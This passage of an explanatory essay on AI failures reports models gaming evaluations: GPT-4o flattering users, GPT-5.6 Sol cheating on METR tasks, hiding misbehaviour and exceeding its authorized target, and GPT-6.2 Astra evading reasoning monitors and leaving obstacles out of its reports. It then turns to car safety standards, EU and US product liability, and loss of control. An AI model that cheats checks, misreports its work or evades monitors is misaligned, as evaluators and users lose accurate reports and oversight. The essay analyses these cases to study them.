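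By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation), which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### A faulty instance, a bad design or a bad reward

Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". The bug itself was less like an outage, because it came from an update that changed the model's weights. By contrast, faults in Anthropic's serving software worsened Claude's answers later that year. Nothing in OpenAI's reports suggests that the updated model flattered people more on some servers than on others, so engineers would not have found the problem by comparing deployments.

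The training software also worked correctly, since it made highly rated responses more likely. The error was in the choice of ratings. OpenAI admitted in its first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This resembles the mistake of the programmer's customer, who wanted multiplication but wrote "sum" in the specification.

But a model that responds correctly to a bad reward can still be a bad product. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, so the update violated OpenAI's own specification. The update also fits Floridi and colleagues' definition of a type that misfunctions, because the previous version did the same job with less of the harmful side effect.

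It is less clear that the updated model was intent misaligned. The system prompt change is evidence for the first condition, since an instruction alone made the same weights flatter people less. To show the second, OpenAI would have had to test whether the model could tell users who wanted an honest assessment from users who wanted encouragement. Neither report describes such a test.

The definition also depends on what the user would prefer. Codex's users presumably wanted code that worked, but some of ChatGPT's users liked the flattery, and the person in *Bloomberg*'s example had asked for affirmations. Taken literally, the definition doesn't count a model as misaligned for giving people the praise they want. OpenAI's remedy was to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which means judging a response by what the user would think of it later. That standard is better, but a company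 can't measure it by having users click a button.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

When a program grades a model's work, the model can get a high score by exploiting the program. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* argues that this isn't new, since social scientists in the 1970s were already describing how people game their targets. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that leading models increasingly tried to cheat on its tasks. A year later, METR couldn't reliably measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating.

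METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). If a model's 50% time horizon is two hours, it should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may work much faster.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times and relies on estimates for the rest. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

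*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the model would complete 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. METR gets a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks and attempts, refitting the curve each time.

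A horizon is an average over uneven results. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In an earlier note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) reported horizons for using a computer by sight that were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

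The horizon estimate becomes fragile when a model can do most of the tasks. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) calculated that if Claude Opus 4.6 had made no mistakes on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Its results would have been strictly better, but the curve fitted to them would have been steeper, which lowers the estimate. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

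### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In its June evaluation of Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. Programs and people look for suspicious runs, and human reviewers then decide how to score them, which greatly affects the result.

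| How METR scores cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual practice | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. The third estimate is at least nine times as long as any task in the suite, so it comes from extending the curve far beyond the data.

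Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares METR to someone who weighs 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 pounds in boots, and who ought to question the scale. The scoring rule made less difference for the earlier GPT-5.4. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item, puts that model at 5.7 hours by the usual rule and 13 hours with cheating allowed, a factor of 2.3, compared with about 24 for Sol.

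Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It works within the rules on four of them and completes three, and it passes the other six by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 90% if cheating counts as success. The 30% figure would be right if the model cheated only on tasks it couldn't do, and the 90% figure would be right if it could have done all six properly.

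Discarding the runs gives an accurate 75% only if the model would have completed the six tasks about as often as the other four. If it cheats mainly when it gets stuck, discarding those runs removes the tasks that are hardest for it. For Sol, discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The data had gaps and the tasks were limited in length. METR also suspects that prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have given a different time horizon for the same weights. And if the reviewers missed some of the cheating, even the 11.3-hour figure counts tasks on which Sol cheated as successes.

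METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research weren't significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this arrangement, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

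### What cheating shows a model can do

Cheating on a programming task often takes skill. The model has to find and exploit a weakness in an unfamiliar system, much as a security tester does. Many of the same runs would have counted as successes if the task had been to find weaknesses in METR's test environment. Someone assessing how dangerous Sol might be therefore shouldn't treat those runs as failures, since they show competence at getting past a checker.

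They show much less about the task that METR set. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, a run that aims only at the score isn't an attempt at the task, so it isn't evidence of whether the model can do the task. Discarding such runs gives the figure of 71 hours, but the confidence interval is enormous, so the remaining attempts reveal little.

There is still a good case for METR's usual rule. A company that asks for a working program and gets one that only passes the tests hasn't got what it asked for, whatever else the model could have done. For that company, 11.3 hours is the most relevant of the three figures. But that figure measures Sol's performance in one harness with one set of instructions, and may be well below its competence.

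METR could learn more by fixing the weaknesses that Sol exploited and rerunning the tasks. This would show whether Sol had been able to solve them properly all along or its cheating had hidden a gap in its competence. The result would be harder to interpret if Sol found new weaknesses to exploit, which it might well do.

Under the Codex paper's definition, the evidence about Sol is nearly the reverse of that about Codex. Nobody knows whether Sol could have solved the tasks on which it cheated. But METR, drawing on its own tests and incidents that OpenAI described, noted that Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. This supports the second condition, because a model can hardly hide forbidden conduct selectively without being able to distinguish it from permitted conduct.

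Even if a task was beyond Sol, the user would presumably have preferred an honest report of failure to a false success, and Sol could certainly have written that report. Cheating can therefore be intent misalignment even when the model isn't able to do the task.

### Whether newer models cheat less

Impossible tasks make this easier to test, because the only good response is to stop or report the problem. OpenAI built an evaluation that includes such tasks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Without production safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never did.

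This may be a real improvement, but OpenAI was testing its own model. Even an independent test would leave a doubt that METR raised in June. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said it might worry more about a model that misbehaved much less, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection. By this argument, a score of 0% isn't enough to show that a model is trustworthy. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to find out whether it is.

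The next release gave some support to that caution. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is somewhat like flattery because it makes the report more pleasant to read without improving the work.

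METR has since added much longer tasks to its suite, including some that a program can't score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. Using human judges removes the automatic checker that a model might exploit, but it rewards whatever impresses the judges, much as the thumbs-up button did for GPT-4o. In this case, the judges didn't consider any of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

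## How engineering standards and product law separate faults from limitations

A car that fails to brake can kill someone, so carmakers and regulators need to establish whether a part broke or the design was never good enough. Engineers have separate safety standards for the two problems. The distinction matters less in product law, where liability depends mostly on what harm followed and how much safety people could expect.

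### Fault, error and failure

Engineers describe a breakdown as a chain of causes. In the version associated with the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie, a fault produces an error, which is an incorrect state inside the system, and a failure occurs when the system stops doing its job.

Suppose a car has a camera facing the road and software that brakes for obstacles. A corroded connector cuts the camera's power, which is the fault. The software keeps using the last picture it received, which shows an empty road. This is the error. A lorry then stops ahead and the car doesn't brake, which is the failure. A fault need not lead to a failure, because if the software detects that the picture has frozen, it can warn the driver before the car needs to brake.

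Other standards use the same words differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a software engineering vocabulary in which an error can be a person's mistake and a fault is how that mistake shows up in the software. If a programmer forgets to check for frozen pictures, her oversight is the error and the missing check is the fault, so the error comes first. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the aircraft, railway and car industries, notes these differences, chooses Laprie's meaning of "fault", and adds that all the definitions treat faults and errors as causes of failure.

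Engineers also separate random failures from systematic ones. Corrosion of a connector is a random failure: it happens in some cars and not in others, and engineers can measure how often. If a camera loses power once in 10 million hours of driving, and the software catches 99% of these cases, an undetected loss occurs about once in a billion hours. A missing check causes systematic failures because every copy of the software lacks it. ISO 26262, as Khlaaf quotes it, says that the cause of a systematic failure "can only be eliminated by a change of the design" or something similar, such as the documentation.

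### Two standards for one car

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, where a system fails or does something its designers didn't intend, typically a camera losing power. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and whether the driver could still avoid a crash. Worse ratings bring stricter requirements for preventing or detecting the fault.

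ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that remain when nothing has broken. It attributes them to functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or conditions in which the system doesn't perform well enough. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver reading a book because he thinks the car can drive itself.

Now suppose the camera is working and a tanker lies on its side across the motorway. The classifier, a neural network trained on photographs of upright vehicles, labels the tanker a bridge, and the car drives on. Every component has worked as designed. The specification was insufficient if the designers never considered overturned vehicles, and the network's performance was insufficient if they did but it still can't recognize such vehicles reliably.

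| | Camera loses power | Classifier misses the tanker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
| Other cars of the same model | Would brake | Would probably miss it too |
| Remedy | Replace the connector and detect lost power | Retrain the network, add radar or restrict where the system operates |
| Evidence of safety | Failure rates of parts and tests of the warning | Driving and simulation in many different situations |

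Collecting enough evidence about the classifier is much harder. If it completed 3 million kilometres of representative driving without missing a vehicle, engineers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one per million kilometres. But the drive might not have included any overturned tankers. Retraining the network to recognize them could also make it worse at something else, so the engineers would have to repeat much of the testing.

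The same distinction applies to chatbots, although neither standard was written for them. The compiler bug that spoiled some of Claude's answers in 2025 was a fault, like the camera without power, while a model that misreads clocks in every deployment has a limitation, like the classifier.

### Why learned software is hard to classify

The boundary between the two standards depends on the specification. If the specification requires the car to detect every vehicle, missing the tanker violates it and only a design change will help, which sounds like a systematic failure under ISO 26262. If it requires the car to detect 99.9% of vehicles, a single miss does not violate it. Engineers can specify a braking distance exactly, but they cannot write down everything a vehicle might look like, which is one reason they train a network on examples.

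In 2021 Delseny and colleagues named two basic differences between learned and conventional software. Data, rather than instructions, mainly determine how learned software behaves, and learning is fundamentally probabilistic, while conventional programs are essentially deterministic. They analysed only systems that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service, which left out some of the hardest cases.

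Even these simpler systems have three kinds of built-in error:

- Approximation error is the distance between the correct rule and the closest rule that the chosen kind of network can represent. A very small network might be unable to separate all tankers from all bridges.
- Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample. If the photographs include no overturned tankers, the best rule for the photographs may not be the best rule for the road.
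- Optimization error arises when training doesn't find the best rule even for the photographs it has.

Here "error" means a distance from an ideal, and practically every learned system has some. Laprie instead uses the word for an incorrect state that a fault produced. He defines a fault as whatever investigators judge or suppose to be the cause, so they could call the missing photographs a fault. ISO 26262 defines a fault more narrowly, as an abnormal condition, and it is normal for a training set to lack rare events.

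Khlaaf argues that the usual safety methods don't transfer well to learned models. Methods based on the failure rates of parts assume that parts fail randomly, and a network's mistakes aren't random in that sense. Methods for critical software assume that careful design determines what a program will do, but a learned model's design determines only how it learns, not what it learns. The older methods still matter for the surrounding software. Khlaaf cites a case where a coding error produced a "not a number" value and caused uncontrolled acceleration.

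She also warns against equating safety with meeting the specification. A self-driving car might be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement would stop it from entering that lane if this forced other drivers travelling at legal speeds to brake or swerve too sharply. A car that met only the first requirement would work as specified but still be dangerous.

Khlaaf's remedy is to borrow the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly, such as motorways in clear weather. If the classifier misses a tanker on a clear motorway, the car has a limitation that its maker must deal with. If someone uses the system in a snowstorm, the failure is closer to a task mismatch. General-purpose models had no such description in 2023, and Khlaaf thought this made their risks intractable to evaluate.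 She points out that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general.

A hospital could follow her advice by approving a language model only for summarizing English discharge letters, and testing it on those. The approach is less suited to a public chatbot, because the chatbot accepts almost any request, whereas a car's driver assistance can be restricted to motorways. The chatbot's developer may also want people to find new uses for it.

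### What the EU AI Act means by "malfunctioning"

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
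- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act doesn't define "malfunctioning", but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) does. Its definition covers "any function of the AI system not performing as intended", as well as any system that falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. The examples of incidents or malfunctions include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. By listing both downtime and misclassifications, the guidance groups together two kinds of problem that the two car standards separate. The guidance is a draft and may change.

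Road vehicles mostly have their own legislation, but the Act treats software that ranks emergency calls as high-risk. Suppose this software rates a heart attack as minor, the ambulance comes late and the caller dies. The death would be reportable if the caller would probably have survived with a correct rating, even if the software had met the 95% accuracy stated in its provider's documentation. This would be true whether a server had crashed or the software had never learned to recognize unusual symptoms.

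This breadth makes sense for a reporting duty, because providers often have to report before they know the cause. Article 73 of the Act normally allows up to 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. The Commission's draft mentions software updates, configuration changes and edited log files as such alterations. An engineer might therefore have to notify the authorities before restoring an earlier version to see whether the problem disappears.

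It is less clear when the duty starts to matter. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a September notice announcing the draft, gave August 2026 as the starting date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, later postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as ranking emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists incident reporting as in force from that day.

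But the reporting duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended law also generally exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The duty is therefore formally in force but may bind few providers before December 2027.

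Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights. This duty covers more than malfunctions, since a stolen model may still work perfectly. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office also has exclusive authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

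### Defective products in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, sets rules on who must pay for damage caused by defective products. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it online, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. The injured person must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

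A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could be expected to use it and, if its purpose is to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so. Automatic braking is meant to prevent collisions, so the last point applies to the car that failed to detect the tanker. A functional insufficiency can therefore be a legal defect even though nothing broke. Advertising matters too, since people may expect more from a car sold as self-driving than from one sold with an emergency aid.

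Under the directive, if an "obvious malfunction" causes damage during foreseeable use, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes. A camera that goes dark on a motorway is fairly similar, but the manufacturer has more room to dispute that failing to detect a tanker is an obvious malfunction. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, as it might with a neural network, the court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely.

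A court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update under their control. A carmaker whose update made the classifier worse at recognizing tankers couldn't escape liability by proving that the original version was better.

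Two other rules favour manufacturers. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists or comes out later, so next year's model recognizing overturned tankers wouldn't by itself prove a defect in this year's. Manufacturers may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. It would be hard to use for overturned tankers, because engineers already know that classifiers are unreliable on unusual objects.

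The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, which many chatbot errors cause. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that told bereaved passengers about a reduced fare that didn't exist. In the best-known case of this kind, a Canadian tribunal in 2024 ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger. The tribunal treated the wrong advice as negligent misrepresentation by the airline, so it didn't have to decide whether the chatbot had malfunctioned or was defective.

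### Three kinds of defect in America

American law distinguishes more finely between kinds of defect. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary that state courts follow to different degrees, divides them into three:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, however careful the manufacturer was.
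- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product isn't reasonably safe without it.
- A product can also be defective because reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the risk and the manufacturer didn't give them.

A badly made connector is a manufacturing defect, since the other cars of that model have good ones. A driver who hit the tanker would probably have to show a design defect, for example by proving that an affordable radar would have detected the tanker. If the carmaker knew about the problem and didn't mention it, the driver could also sue over the missing warning. A warning wouldn't necessarily protect the carmaker, because under the *Restatement* a warning is not a substitute for a reasonably safe design.

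This division is close to the philosophers' distinction between a bad instance and a bad type, and it raises the same difficulty for software. Identical copies can't depart from their shared design, so most complaints about a language model's weights would concern its design or its warnings. A server's wrong configuration could more plausibly count as a manufacturing defect, if a court accepts that an online service is a product. The *Restatement* defines products mainly as tangible goods and extends the term to other things only when people obtain and use them in a similar way.

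The test for a design defect could be useful for language models because it requires the claimant to identify a specific alternative design. Suppose a chatbot invents a drug dose and a patient takes it. The claimant could point to a comparable model that gives no answer when its confidence is low. The developer could reply that this model also fails to give many correct answers. The court would then have to weigh the harm the alternative would prevent against the help that users would lose.

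### How broadly to use the word

Bengio and colleagues use "malfunctions" more broadly than any of the engineering standards, to cover loss of control as well as unreliable output. They define reliability as how far a system "functions as intended by the developer or user". Reliability failures include invented facts, mistakes in basic reasoning, failures on unfamiliar inputs, misuse of tools, and poor coordination between AI agents. Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. They say current systems lack the capabilities for this, and experts disagree about whether loss of control is plausible.

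Such a broad category is useful because it covers what misuse and effects on society leave out, mainly harm from a system's own unintended behaviour. Governments can use this division without knowing exactly why a system failed, which helps because even developers often can't explain a model's behaviour or predict how it will fail. If officials counted only proven faults, they would miss most of the incidents they need to know about.

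The definition of reliability still leaves a problem when the developer and the user intend different things. If a user wants flattery and the developer wants honesty, the chatbot fails one of them whatever it does. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request is unreliable by the user's standard but reliable by the developer's.

The broad category also combines risks that change differently as models become more competent. A model that invents legal cases needs better knowledge or better judgement about when to decline. A system could escape human control only if it were very good at planning, acting on its own and evading oversight. Greater competence should therefore reduce many reliability failures, but it could make loss of control more likely if the models also had harmful goals, so a single count of "malfunctions" could fall while the more serious risk grew.

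Bengio and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving different remedies for the two risks. To reduce invented facts, a developer can have the model look up information in a database. For loss of control, they discuss monitoring a model's written reasoning and examining its internal workings. Looking up facts wouldn't stop a capable system from hiding what it was doing, and might make the system more effective.
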